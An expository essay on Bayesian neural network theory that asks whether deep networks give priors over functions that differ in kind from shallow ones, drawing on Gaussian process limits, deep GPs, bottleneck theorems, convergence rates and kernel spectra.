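# Does depth make a neural network's prior over functions different in kind from a shallow network's?

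## Random networks as distributions over functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) and feeds the results into the next round of sums. Each round of sums and activations between input and output is a hidden layer, and each sum with its activation is a hidden unit. The number of units in a layer is its width. A shallow network has one hidden layer, and a deep network has two or more. Papers that also count the output layer call a shallow network "two-layer".

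Training starts from random weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function, so the architecture and the weight distribution together define a probability distribution over functions, which is the network's prior. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether a stack of hidden layers can produce priors that a single hidden layer cannot, or whether depth only changes details that a different activation function or weight scale could also change.

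The simplest case has one input and N hidden units:

f(x) = b + v₁ tanh(a₁ + u₁x) + … + v_N tanh(a_N + u_N x)

If every a, b, u and v is drawn from a bell curve, f is a random function, and each new draw gives a different curve. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, plotted such curves for shallow networks with 1,000 hidden units. Raising the standard deviation of the input weights u from 1 to 5 made the curves much wigglier. Plotting the curves makes a prior easy to judge, which is hard to do from the weights alone. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, had already argued that a prior on weights has no direct meaning and that "what matters is the prior over functions computed by the network". Physicists now teach the same view. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the whole ensemble of draws as the fundamental object,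 since a freshly initialised network is a single draw from it.

### Why the prior matters when data are few

In Bayesian learning, each function starts with a prior probability. We multiply that probability by how likely the function makes the observations, then rescale the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, and a prediction is an average over it. Two functions that fit the data equally well therefore keep the relative odds they had in the prior. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, and the prior alone determines their relative probabilities in the posterior.

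The universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about shallow networks, therefore settles little about their priors over functions. Lawrence (2013) made this point in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, a talk at Microsoft Research: "Universal approximator arguments ignore interesting priors." The theorem guarantees that one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. As Halverson points out, it gives neither the number of units needed nor a way to find the weights. It also doesn't give the probability that a random network will land near the function.

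The prior over functions may matter even though most networks get their weights from gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule. *Analyzing Priors on Deep Networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) argues that a good prior is also a good recipe for initial weights and for regularisation (penalties that discourage implausible functions), and that the search for weights should be easier if a larger share of weight settings gives sensible functions. These are plausibility arguments. The case is much stronger for a strictly Bayesian network, because no realistic amount of data can make a kind of function probable if its prior probability is practically zero.

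### Gaussian processes, with two data points

Gaussian processes (GPs) are the best-understood priors over functions. A GP is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel specify it completely. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so it determines how much knowing the value at one input reduces uncertainty about the value at another.

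With the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), we can predict f(1) from the noiseless measurements f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 2. Before any data, f(1) has mean 0 and variance 1. The two observed values have covariance e⁻² ≈ 0.135 with each other, and f(1) has covariance e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 with each of them. The standard rule for conditioning Gaussians gives both observations the same coefficient, 0.607/(1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.534. The posterior mean is therefore 0.534 × (1 + 2) ≈ 1.60, and the posterior variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 ≈ 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.59. The data have little effect at x = 5, where the posterior mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is back to 1.00.

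Replacing the kernel with exp(−|x − x′|) leaves the covariance at distance 2 unchanged at e⁻², so both priors give the pair of observations the same probability density, and the data favour neither. But the covariance at distance 1 is now e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and the same arithmetic predicts f(1) ≈ 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.87. The difference from the earlier prediction of 1.60 comes entirely from the prior.

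The posterior variance in this calculation depended only on the positions of the measurements, not their values. Had the values been 100 and −40, the variance at x = 1 would have been the same. With a fixed kernel, the data change the predicted curve but not which inputs the model treats as similar.

Each kernel also defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The RKHS consists of all finite sums f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), each with squared norm Σ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), together with the limits of such sums in this norm. The posterior mean in the first calculation, 0.743 k(x, 0) + 1.900 k(x, 2), is one of these sums, and it has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that pass through the two points. In general, noiseless GP prediction picks the function with the smallest norm that fits the data. Random draws from a GP are rougher than the functions in its RKHS and,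 except for kernels with finitely many features, lie outside it with probability one.

### How the question arose

Radford Neal showed that a shallow network with random weights converges to a Gaussian process as its number of hidden units, N, grows. The network's output is a sum of N terms, each a hidden unit's activation times its output weight. To keep the variance of the sum finite as N grows, each output weight needs a variance proportional to 1/N. The central limit theorem then makes the output Gaussian at one input and jointly Gaussian at several. This argument shows that the limiting Gaussian process exists but does not give its kernel. In 1996, Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* derived the kernel for certain activation functions and weight priors, which made it possible to compute an infinitely wide network's predictions.

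In a layer of 10,000 units, each unit supplies about one ten-thousandth of the variance, and this share falls to zero in the infinite-width limit. Hidden units become, in Neal's phrase, "individually of no importance". In a finite network, a hidden unit may come to respond to something useful in the data, such as a stroke of a digit, and several outputs can share it. The Gaussian limit has no such units, and the functions at different outputs are independent. David MacKay, the physicist who pioneered Bayesian neural networks, asked in a 1997 tutorial whether the field had thrown out the baby with the bathwater. More layers do not help by themselves, because the same argument applies layer by layer and leads to another GP with a different kernel, though the theorems came decades later.

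In a recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe a pass through a very wide random network as sampling a function from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on architecture, activation and initialisation. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that this behaviour could be a reason to avoid the infinite-width limit, since it implies that the model has no hierarchical representation.

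Neal's own solution was to draw the output weights from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, so that a few of them stay large however wide the layer is, and their units keep a visible effect. Neal (1994) suspected that the most interesting priors would mix Gaussian and heavy-tailed weights in networks with more than one hidden layer. With heavy-tailed weights, however, the convenient matrix formulas no longer apply, and one has to go back to simulating actual networks.

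The other way out keeps the GPs and composes them. Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, used the output of one GP as the input of the next. A deep Gaussian process (deep GP) of depth L is the random function

f(x) = f_L(f_{L−1}(… f₂(f₁(x)) …))

with every component of every f_ℓ an independent draw from a GP. Their motive was small data. The deep models of the day needed large datasets, and a fully Bayesian model might show whether depth pays off without them. On 150 images of handwritten digits, they compared depths by a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over all its functions. Five layers scored best, and five was the deepest model they tried. This is suggestive at most. The gap between the bound and the true marginal likelihood can vary with depth, so a higher bound does not guarantee a better model.

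Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, explained that a deep GP corresponds to a network with a bottleneck, a narrow layer of fixed finite width, between each pair of infinitely wide layers. The bottlenecks make the network's representation of the input random, and data can revise it. If all the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the network instead tends to an ordinary GP. Its layers collapse into what Duvenaud and colleagues call a deep kernel, which amounts to one fixed representation of the input. Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Expectation Propagation and Probabilistic Backpropagation*, called deep GPs formally equivalent to networks with several infinitely wide hidden layers, and arguably more flexible than other deep models. That description of the equivalence leaves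 out the bottlenecks, so it can be confused with the ordinary GP limit.

### Four senses of "different in kind"

A claim that deep priors differ in kind from shallow ones can mean at least four things:

1. The priors allow different functions at all. A prior allows a function if a random draw has some positive probability of staying within any given tolerance of it.
2. One prior is Gaussian in its joint law and the other is not.
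3. The priors spread their variance differently over frequencies. One can write a random function as a sum of waves with random amplitudes, and the kernel fixes the variance at each frequency. How fast that variance falls as frequency rises is the kernel's eigenvalue decay.
4. Their posteriors learn at different speeds. The posterior contraction rate is the speed, in the number of observations n, at which the posterior concentrates on the true function. It always refers to some class of true functions, and a prior that is quick on one class may be slow on another.

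Deep and shallow priors are hardest to tell apart by which functions they allow. By universal approximation, a wide enough shallow network with Gaussian weights gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every continuous function on a bounded region. Depth cannot add any continuous functions to this set, but it can change how many units a given function requires, which is a difference in size and probability.

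The two kernels from the worked example show that priors can be alike in one sense and different in another. Both priors are Gaussian, and both allow every continuous function on an interval, but their spectra differ greatly. The squared-exponential kernel's weight at frequency 5 is about four millionths of its weight at frequency zero. For the exponential kernel the fraction is about four hundredths, some ten thousand times larger. The RKHS norm divides a function's energy at each frequency by the kernel's weight there, so fine detail adds more to the norm when the weight decays fast. A function with a kink can have finite norm under the exponential kernel but never under the squared-exponential one.

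Learning speed follows. Suppose the true function of one variable has just one derivative and the measurements are noisy. The error under the exponential kernel falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so going from ten thousand observations to a hundred million cuts it tenfold. Under the squared-exponential kernel, with its width held fixed, the error falls only like a power of 1/log n, and 1/log n merely halves over the same range. (Fitting the width to the data removes most of this handicap.)

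Changing a shallow network's activation can change the smoothness of its random functions without adding depth. According to Neal, a wide shallow network with smooth activations gives functions whose correlation at short distances d falls off like 1 − d², as the squared-exponential kernel does up to scale, while step activations give 1 − d, as the exponential kernel does. A difference in spectrum between a deep and a shallow network is therefore weak evidence that depth is special, unless no choice of activation in a shallow network would produce the same difference.

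Two priors can also share a kernel and still differ. Composing two one-dimensional GPs, each with the squared-exponential kernel k from the example, gives a deep GP. Given the inner function f₁, the outer one is a GP whose covariance between x and x′ is exp(−(f₁(x) − f₁(x′))²/2), and averaging over f₁ gives 1/√(3 − 2k(x, x′)). An ordinary GP with this averaged kernel has the same variance as the deep GP at every frequency, and each single value f(x) is a standard Gaussian in both. But their joint distributions differ. The fourth moment of f(2) − f(0) divided by its squared variance is about 5.1 in the deep GP, compared with 3 in the ordinary GP, where the difference is Gaussian. Some draws of f₁ map 0 and 2 to nearly the same value, which makes the two outputs strongly correlated, while others map them far apart, which leaves the outputs almost independent. Observed values provide evidence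 about which of these happened, so data can change which inputs the deep GP treats as similar, which is impossible in an ordinary GP.

A non-Gaussian prior does not by itself make learning faster. For example, suppose we multiply a GP by a random factor that is ½ or 2 with equal probability. The resulting prior is not Gaussian, and the data now also provide information about the factor. But the posterior contracts at the same rate, up to a constant, because rescaling a GP doesn't change how fast its eigenvalues decay.

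## Limit theorems for wide networks, with and without narrow layers

To get from Neal's central-limit argument to a kernel, we have to average over the weights of the hidden units. Take a shallow network with D inputs and N hidden units:

f(x) = b + v₁φ(g₁(x)) + … + v_N φ(g_N(x)), where gⱼ(x) = aⱼ + uⱼ·x

Here φ is the activation function, and all the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The biases b and aⱼ have variance σ_b², the components of uⱼ have variance σ_w²/D, and the output weights vⱼ have variance σ_w²/N. Each gⱼ is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is exactly a GP, with kernel K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/D. Applying φ destroys this Gaussianity, and by Neal's argument the sum over many units restores it. The kernel of the limit is

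K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are the values of one gⱼ at x and x′.

Each output has its own output weights, so the covariance between any two outputs is zero at any width. In this limit the outputs are also jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent.

This independence is what makes the step to deeper networks possible. The sums that enter a second hidden layer are the outputs of a shallow network. If the first layer is infinitely wide, these sums are independent GPs with kernel K₁, and the same calculation applies with K₁ in place of K₀. In general,

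K_ℓ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are now Gaussian with variances K_{ℓ−1}(x, x) and K_{ℓ−1}(x′, x′) and covariance K_{ℓ−1}(x, x′). After L hidden layers, the recursion arrives at K_L, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel of the network.

The expectation has a closed form for some activations, including the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which we multiply by √2 to keep the variance constant from layer to layer. With no biases and σ_w = 1, a correlation of cos θ between two inputs becomes (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π in the next layer. Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0, which one hidden layer raises to 1/π ≈ 0.318 and a second raises to 0.494.

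Cho and Saul derived such formulas in 2009, but their justification for iterating them was wrong, as Matthews and colleagues point out. Cho and Saul composed a kernel's feature map with itself, which is undefined when the map's output has a different dimension from its input.

### Why the recursion needs a proof

The recursion assumes that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs, but in a finite network only the first layer does. Units in later layers also share the random weights below them, so they depend on one another and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. In principle, the small errors in one layer could change the limit of the next.

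Lee and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by taking the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting at the input. Matthews and colleagues (2018) proved the more realistic version, in which all the layers widen together, each at its own rate. Their proof uses the fact that the units of a layer, though dependent, are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them doesn't change their joint distribution. It then applies a 1958 central limit theorem for sums of exchangeable variables.

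The proof requires φ to be continuous and to grow at most linearly, which holds for all the usual activations. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because there are activations that turn a Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, for which the central limit theorem with 1/N variance scaling fails.

The weights need not be Gaussian for the limit to be a Gaussian process. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Hanin with the first proof of this. Their proof replaces the weights with Gaussians of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and bounds the error of each replacement. So above the first layer, only the variance of the weights affects the limit. The shape of the distribution still matters for biases and first-layer weights, because a first-layer unit sums only D weighted inputs and one bias, however wide the network is.

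### A deep kernel is not a deep Gaussian process

A deep network whose layers are all wide is thus still a single Gaussian process with independent outputs, and its depth affects only the kernel. Duvenaud and colleagues note that a network with one hidden layer can have exactly the same prior. By Mercer's theorem, any kernel is an inner product of fixed features, possibly infinitely many, and these features can serve as hidden units with random output weights. Any difference between the priors of wide deep networks and wide shallow ones must therefore be a difference between kernels. An ordinary shallow network may still be unable to match a deep one, because the features need not have the form φ(a + u·x).

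Duvenaud and colleagues describe two constructions that lead to different priors. The simpler one stacks layers of fixed features h₁ and h₂ and leaves only the final weights w random:

f(x) = w·h₂(h₁(x)), with kernel k(x, x′) = h₂(h₁(x))·h₂(h₁(x′))

This is a GP with a deep kernel. The NNGP is one too, even though its hidden weights are random. An infinitely wide layer averages over so many weights that every draw gives the same kernel, so the hidden layers act as if they were fixed.

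The other construction, the deep GP, places narrow bottleneck layers between the wide layers. Each bottleneck node is a random weighted sum of the features below it. The weight matrix between two consecutive wide layers is then a product of two smaller matrices, so its rank is at most the number of nodes in the bottleneck. With three nodes, for example, the upper layers receive only three numbers for each input. Averaging over the random weights gives an equivalent description as a narrow network whose hidden units are the bottleneck nodes, each with its own random activation function drawn from a GP.

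A genuine composition of GPs is non-Gaussian at every finite depth, as *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (2026) notes.

### The bottleneck theorem

Duvenaud and colleagues argued informally for the link between bottlenecks and deep GPs. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) proved it in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*. They split the network at its bottlenecks into blocks F₁, …, F_B, so that the network is the composition F_B(…F₂(F₁(x))…). As all the hidden layers inside the blocks widen while the bottlenecks keep their fixed widths, each block converges to a GP with an NNGP kernel, and the network converges in distribution to the composition of those GPs. The activation function has to satisfy the same growth condition as before, and the bottleneck units may have their own activations.

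Even if each block converges, the convergence of the whole network still needs proof, because the limit of a composition is not always the composition of the limits. This can fail even for ordinary functions. Let gₙ(z) = nz·exp(−nz) for z ≥ 0. At every fixed z, gₙ(z) tends to 0 as n grows. The inputs zₙ = 1/n also tend to 0, but gₙ(zₙ) = 1/e ≈ 0.37 for every n. Similarly, the second block of a bottleneck network receives its input from the first block, and that input keeps changing as the first block widens.

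Agrawal and colleagues need the later block to converge uniformly over inputs in any bounded region. They prove this by repeating the proof of Matthews and colleagues with a convergent sequence of inputs in place of fixed ones. Inputs outside the bounded region don't prevent convergence, because the bottleneck values have bounded variance and so are rarely far from zero. The remaining error comes from evaluating the limiting GP at bottleneck values that have not yet reached their own limit, and it vanishes because the GP's kernel is continuous.

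The converse of the theorem is false, because some deep GPs are not limits of such networks. One counterexample is a GP with the linear kernel xᵀGx′, where the matrix G gives some input directions more weight than others. The weights in the theorem are independent and identically distributed, so the NNGP kernel stays the same when we rotate both inputs together, and no wide limit can give one direction more weight than another. Agrawal and colleagues also mention the kernel that comes from the activation max(0, z)², which grows too fast for the theorem. Both examples are fairly ordinary, so facts about bottleneck networks do not necessarily apply to all deep GPs.

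Widening the bottleneck itself leads back to an ordinary GP. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for a network with a single bottleneck of width H, with an activation on the bottleneck units and the usual scaling of the weights above them. The part of the network above the bottleneck depends on the bottleneck values only through averages of the form

(1/H) Σᵢ φ(fᵢ(x))φ(fᵢ(x′)),

where the fᵢ are independent draws from the GP below. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to the expectation in the NNGP recursion. The bottleneck becomes one more wide layer, and the prior is that of the all-wide network with the same number of hidden layers. (A narrow bottleneck can be the better model: on the three small datasets they tried, the likelihood peaked at a finite width.) They left the case of several bottlenecks open.

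### When is a composition Gaussian?

*The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) gives a criterion, covering both neural networks and deep GPs, for when a composition of random functions is a GP. Let f₂ be a GP with kernel k₂, and let f₁ be any random function that supplies its inputs. For a fixed draw of f₁, the composition f₂(f₁(x)) is Gaussian, with conditional covariance k₂(f₁(x), f₁(x′)). Over all draws of f₁, the composition is a GP if and only if this conditional covariance is the same for almost every draw.

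The proof takes one line. Fix a finite set of inputs, let K be the random matrix of conditional covariances, and let t be any vector. Then

E[exp(−½ tᵀKt)] ≥ exp(−½ tᵀE[K]t)

by Jensen's inequality. The left side is the characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the distribution) of the composition, and the right side is that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. Since the exponential is strictly convex, the two sides agree for all t only if K is constant.

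The criterion is exact, so it also applies at finite width. Suppose the activation takes only the values −1 and 1. Its square is always 1, so the conditional variance at a single input is the same in every draw, and the output there is exactly Gaussian at any width. For two inputs, the conditional covariance depends on how many hidden units have the same sign at both, which varies between draws, so the network is not a GP at any finite width. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) rederives the NNGP limit by the same conditioning: each layer is exactly Gaussian given the second-moment matrix of the layer below, and the variance of that matrix shrinks as one over the width.

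Pleiss and Cunningham used the criterion to derive a collapse theorem for deep GPs. If each inner layer consists of many independent GPs in parallel, and the widths go to infinity one layer after another, starting from the input, the deep GP converges to a single ordinary GP. The conditions on the kernels are mild, and the standard kernels satisfy them or have close approximations that do. Pleiss and Cunningham expect the same result when all the widths grow together, but did not prove it.

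This is more surprising than the corresponding result for neural networks, which gain capacity as they widen. A deep GP with suitable kernels already allows every continuous function at width one, since its inner layers can come arbitrarily close to the identity while the last layer represents the function. Widening it adds no functions and removes the non-Gaussianity. So for a composition of GPs to give a prior that differs in kind from a GP, the layers in between have to stay narrow.

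### Two squared-exponential layers

Pleiss and Cunningham work out the limit for a deep GP made of two squared-exponential layers, also called radial basis function (RBF) layers. The inner layer consists of H independent GPs on D-dimensional inputs, and the kernels are

k₁(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2D)) and k₂(y, y′) = exp(−|y − y′|²/(2H)).

Without the division by H, squared distances in the inner layer would grow in proportion to H, and the outputs at different inputs would become independent.

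For each inner GP, the difference between its values at x and x′ is Gaussian with variance s = 2(1 − k₁(x, x′)). The outer kernel is a product of H factors, one per inner GP. Averaging each factor over its Gaussian difference gives (1 + s/H)^(−1/2), so the covariance of the deep GP is (1 + s/H)^(−H/2). At H = 1 this is the 1/√(3 − 2k) of the earlier one-dimensional example. As H grows, it tends to exp(−s/2), which is

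exp(exp(−|x − x′|²/(2D)) − 1).

The same calculation gives the spread of the conditional covariance over draws of the inner layer. For the one-dimensional inputs 0 and 2:

| Width H | Mean conditional covariance | Standard deviation | Fourth moment of f(2) − f(0) over squared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.327 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.154 | 3.23 |
| 100 | 0.424 | 0.051 | 3.02 |
| ∞ | 0.421 | 0 | 3 |

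At width 1, the conditional covariance varies so much between draws that we can learn a good deal about it from the data. At width 100, there is little to learn about it, and the fourth moment is close to the Gaussian value of 3.

Expanding the outer exponential gives the limiting kernel as e⁻¹(1 + k₁ + k₁²/2 + k₁³/6 + …). Each power k₁ᵐ is again a squared-exponential kernel, with its length scale divided by √m. The limit is therefore a sum of independent GPs: a random constant, a copy of the inner GP, and a series of copies that vary faster and have shrinking variance. This prior can be defined directly as that sum, without composing GPs.

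### How fast finite networks approach the limit

Limit theorems are of little use for real networks unless the limit is close at realistic widths. Closeness is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average gap (mean or root mean square) between the network and the GP over all ways of drawing the two from shared randomness. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) collects the known rates. For Gaussian weights, any fixed depth and a fixed finite set of inputs, the distance is at most of order N^(−1/2). The bound improves to 1/N if the NNGP kernel is non-degenerate on those inputs.

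The constants in such bounds depend on the inputs. For polynomial activations and one hidden layer, Wiederhold and colleagues show that the constant grows at most like the square root of the number of inputs n, so the bound at width N is √(n/N). With a million inputs and a width of a thousand, the bound is about 32, which is too large to guarantee anything about the total error. They remove the growth by measuring the error per input, and then prove an N^(−1/2) bound on the largest gap anywhere in a bounded region. For deeper networks with smooth activations, the best rate they list for the whole function is N^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times the width. These are all upper bounds, so the true distance may well shrink faster.

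Depth slows convergence to the Gaussian limit. Matthews and colleagues compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the limiting GP at ten inputs. The discrepancy fell as the networks widened, but at equal width it was larger for deeper networks. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proved a convergence rate of N^(−1/2) in the width N for non-Gaussian weights and asked how fast depth may grow with width before the Gaussian limit fails. Celli's general theorem allows a depth of order (log₂ N)^(1/3), or only about 2.7 at a width of one million, which is surely too pessimistic. In special cases, such as ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, evaluated at a single input, Celli obtains a bound of order L/N, the ratio of depth to width.

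For networks with Gaussian biases and smooth bounded activations, Giovagnini and colleagues bound the distance from the Gaussian limit by a constant times 1/√N₁ + … + 1/√N_L, where N_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ. A layer of 10,000 units adds 0.01 to this sum, while a layer of four units adds 0.5, however wide the others are. A large upper bound does not prove that the distance is large, but the bottleneck theorem shows that a network with such a narrow layer does not approach any Gaussian limit as the other layers widen.

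*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the distance between a shallow network and its GP approximation at any time during training by gradient descent. The bound shrinks polynomially with width.

### What the limits leave open

Pleiss and Cunningham explain that every finite network with Gaussian weights is a composition of degenerate GPs. Given the layer below, each layer is a GP whose kernel has only finitely many features. So a real network is neither the all-wide limit nor the deep GP that arises when narrow layers sit between infinitely wide ones, and the theorems do not show which limit better describes its behaviour.

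Two priors can also be close overall and still give very different posteriors. If the priors converge, the posteriors for a fixed dataset converge too under mild conditions, a result that Pleiss and Cunningham take from Hron and colleagues. But a large dataset rules out nearly all of the prior, and the posterior depends on the small part that is left, where two close priors can still differ by a large factor.

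The theorems also depend on scaling the weight variances in proportion to one over the width. Celli notes that the loss of learned features in the resulting limit has led researchers to study other scalings and limits.

Direct comparisons are few and small. Matthews and colleagues ran long simulations of Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 units and compared their predictions with those of the limiting GP. The two agreed closely on five of six datasets, even at this modest width. On the sixth, which had 100 training measurements of yacht hulls with six input variables each, the finite network predicted clearly better, although they had tuned the variances of both models to suit the GP. It had the most input variables of the six datasets, but one exception is not enough to show whether that was the reason.

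## Spectral comparisons: do deep and shallow kernels contain the same functions?

In a network whose hidden layers are all very wide, depth affects the prior only through the kernel, so comparing deep and shallow priors means comparing kernels. The sharpest comparisons assume that every input has length one and so lies on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The NNGP kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and we can write it as κ(ρ), where ρ = x·x′ is the cosine of that angle. A kernel of this form is a dot-product kernel. For a ReLU network without biases, the formula for one layer given earlier becomes

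R(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)·ρ)/π,

and L hidden layers apply R to ρ L times in a row.

### Frequencies on a sphere

Any reasonable function on a circle is a sum of sines and cosines. On higher-dimensional spheres, it is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree k. Degree 0 is the constant function, degree 1 consists of linear functions such as x₁, and degree 2 includes x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². Harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster, so k acts as a frequency. A sphere in three dimensions has 2k + 1 independent harmonics of degree k, and in d dimensions their number grows like k^(d−2).

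Rotating both inputs together leaves a dot-product kernel unchanged, so all dot-product kernels have the spherical harmonics as their eigenfunctions and differ only in their eigenvalues μ_k, one for each degree k. If we write a random draw from the Gaussian process as a sum of harmonics, the coefficients are independent Gaussians, and those of degree k have variance μ_k.

The eigenvalues also determine the RKHS. A function with coefficients a belongs to it if the sum of a²/μ_k over all harmonics is finite. If the eigenvalues of two kernels stay within a constant factor of each other at every degree, this sum is finite for the same functions, so the two RKHSs are the same set. If μ_k falls like k^(−2s), the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order s, roughly the functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable (s can be a fraction).

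### Why extra ReLU layers do not change the decay

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, showed that the decay depends only on how κ behaves at its two endpoints, where the inputs point in the same direction (ρ = 1) or in opposite directions (ρ = −1). Suppose that κ is smooth in between and that for small t

κ(1 − t) = a polynomial in t + c₊t^ν + smaller terms,
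κ(−1 + t) = a polynomial in t + c₋t^ν + smaller terms,

where ν is not an integer. Then μ_k is asymptotically a constant times (c₊ + c₋)k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k, and the same constant times (c₊ − c₋)k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k. If the bracket is zero, the eigenvalues of that parity fall faster.

Fourier series behave similarly. A smooth function has very little weight at high frequencies, and a kink adds some. For a small angle θ, t = 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so t^(3/2) is approximately proportional to |θ|³, which has a mild kink at θ = 0. The proof integrates by parts until the kink prevents another step. It then subtracts multiples of simple functions such as (1 − ρ²)^ν, which have the same kink and whose eigenvalues have a closed form.

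For the ReLU, R(1 − t) = 1 − t + ct^(3/2) + …, with c = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30. A second layer applies R to this expression:

R(R(1 − t)) = 1 − (t − ct^(3/2)) + ct^(3/2) + … = 1 − t + 2ct^(3/2) + …

The exponent is still 3/2, and only the coefficient has changed. Each further layer adds another c to the coefficient. The eigenvalues of a ReLU network's NNGP kernel therefore decay as k^(−d−2) at every depth, and their constant factor grows linearly with the number of layers. At the opposite endpoint the exponent is also 3/2, but the coefficient shrinks with depth. The table gives the coefficients in units of c and the resulting factors at even and odd frequencies.

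| Hidden layers | c₊ | c₋ | Even frequencies (c₊ + c₋) | Odd frequencies (c₊ − c₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.30 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 3.80 |

Going from one hidden layer to four roughly doubles the variance at high even frequencies, but the variance of a single harmonic in three dimensions falls by a factor of about 100,000 between degree 10 and degree 100, whatever the depth. Apart from the zero in the first row, the RKHS is the same at every depth: the Sobolev space of order d/2 + 1. With ten inputs, a function needs six derivatives to belong to it. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere, equal decay also means equal learning rates up to constants. The theorem describes only the high-frequency tail, and Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that depth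 can still change the rest of the spectrum.

Most of this literature also studies the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the infinite-width limit of the inner product between the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to all the weights. The NTK describes gradient descent in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. It differs from the prior's covariance but obeys a similar recursion. That recursion includes the derivative of the ReLU, a step function, which lowers the exponent ν from 3/2 to 1/2. Bietti and Bach found that the NTK's eigenvalues decay as k^(−d) at every depth. The constant multiplying k^(−d) grows quadratically with depth, or linearly if we rescale the kernel to fix its value at ρ = 1.

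They also compared random ReLU features at finite width, on data from a sphere in four dimensions. With √n units per layer for n observations, one hidden layer predicted better than two, although it had fewer weights. So at finite width, a second hidden layer can make predictions worse, at least when only the output weights are trained.

### Missing odd functions, and a kernel without layers

The zero in the table is a real exception. The ReLU is the sum of |z|/2, which is even, and z/2, which is linear. In a shallow network without biases, the |z|/2 parts add up to an even function of the input and the z/2 parts to a linear one. Such a network cannot approximate x₁x₂x₃, for example, however wide it is. A second hidden layer removes this restriction, so depth does change which functions the prior allows in this case. But random biases in the shallow network remove it too. I don't count this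 as a benefit of depth, since nearly all practical networks have biases and the universal approximation theorem assumes them.

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c|x − x′|), is much simpler than the NTK but has the same exponent. On the sphere, it equals 1 − c√(2t) + … near ρ = 1, so the exponent is 1/2. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the NTK of a shallow ReLU network with biases has the same RKHS as the Laplace kernel. For deeper networks, they could prove only that the RKHS is at least as large. Numerically, the eigenvalues for five hidden layers fell with a slope of −1.94 on the circle and −2.75 on the sphere in three dimensions. The Laplace kernel had the same slopes, which are close to the theoretical −2 and −3.

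At about the same time as Bietti and Bach, Chen and Xu (2020) used a different method in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* to prove the remaining inclusion, that the NTK's RKHS at any depth lies inside the Laplace kernel's. The RKHS of a kernel K₁ lies inside that of K₂ exactly when subtracting K₁ from some multiple of K₂ leaves a valid kernel. For dot-product kernels, it is enough that the power series of this difference has no negative coefficients. Chen and Xu showed that the coefficients of ρⁿ, where ρ is the dot product, shrink like n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at least that fast for the NTK at any depth. Subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves no negative coefficients.

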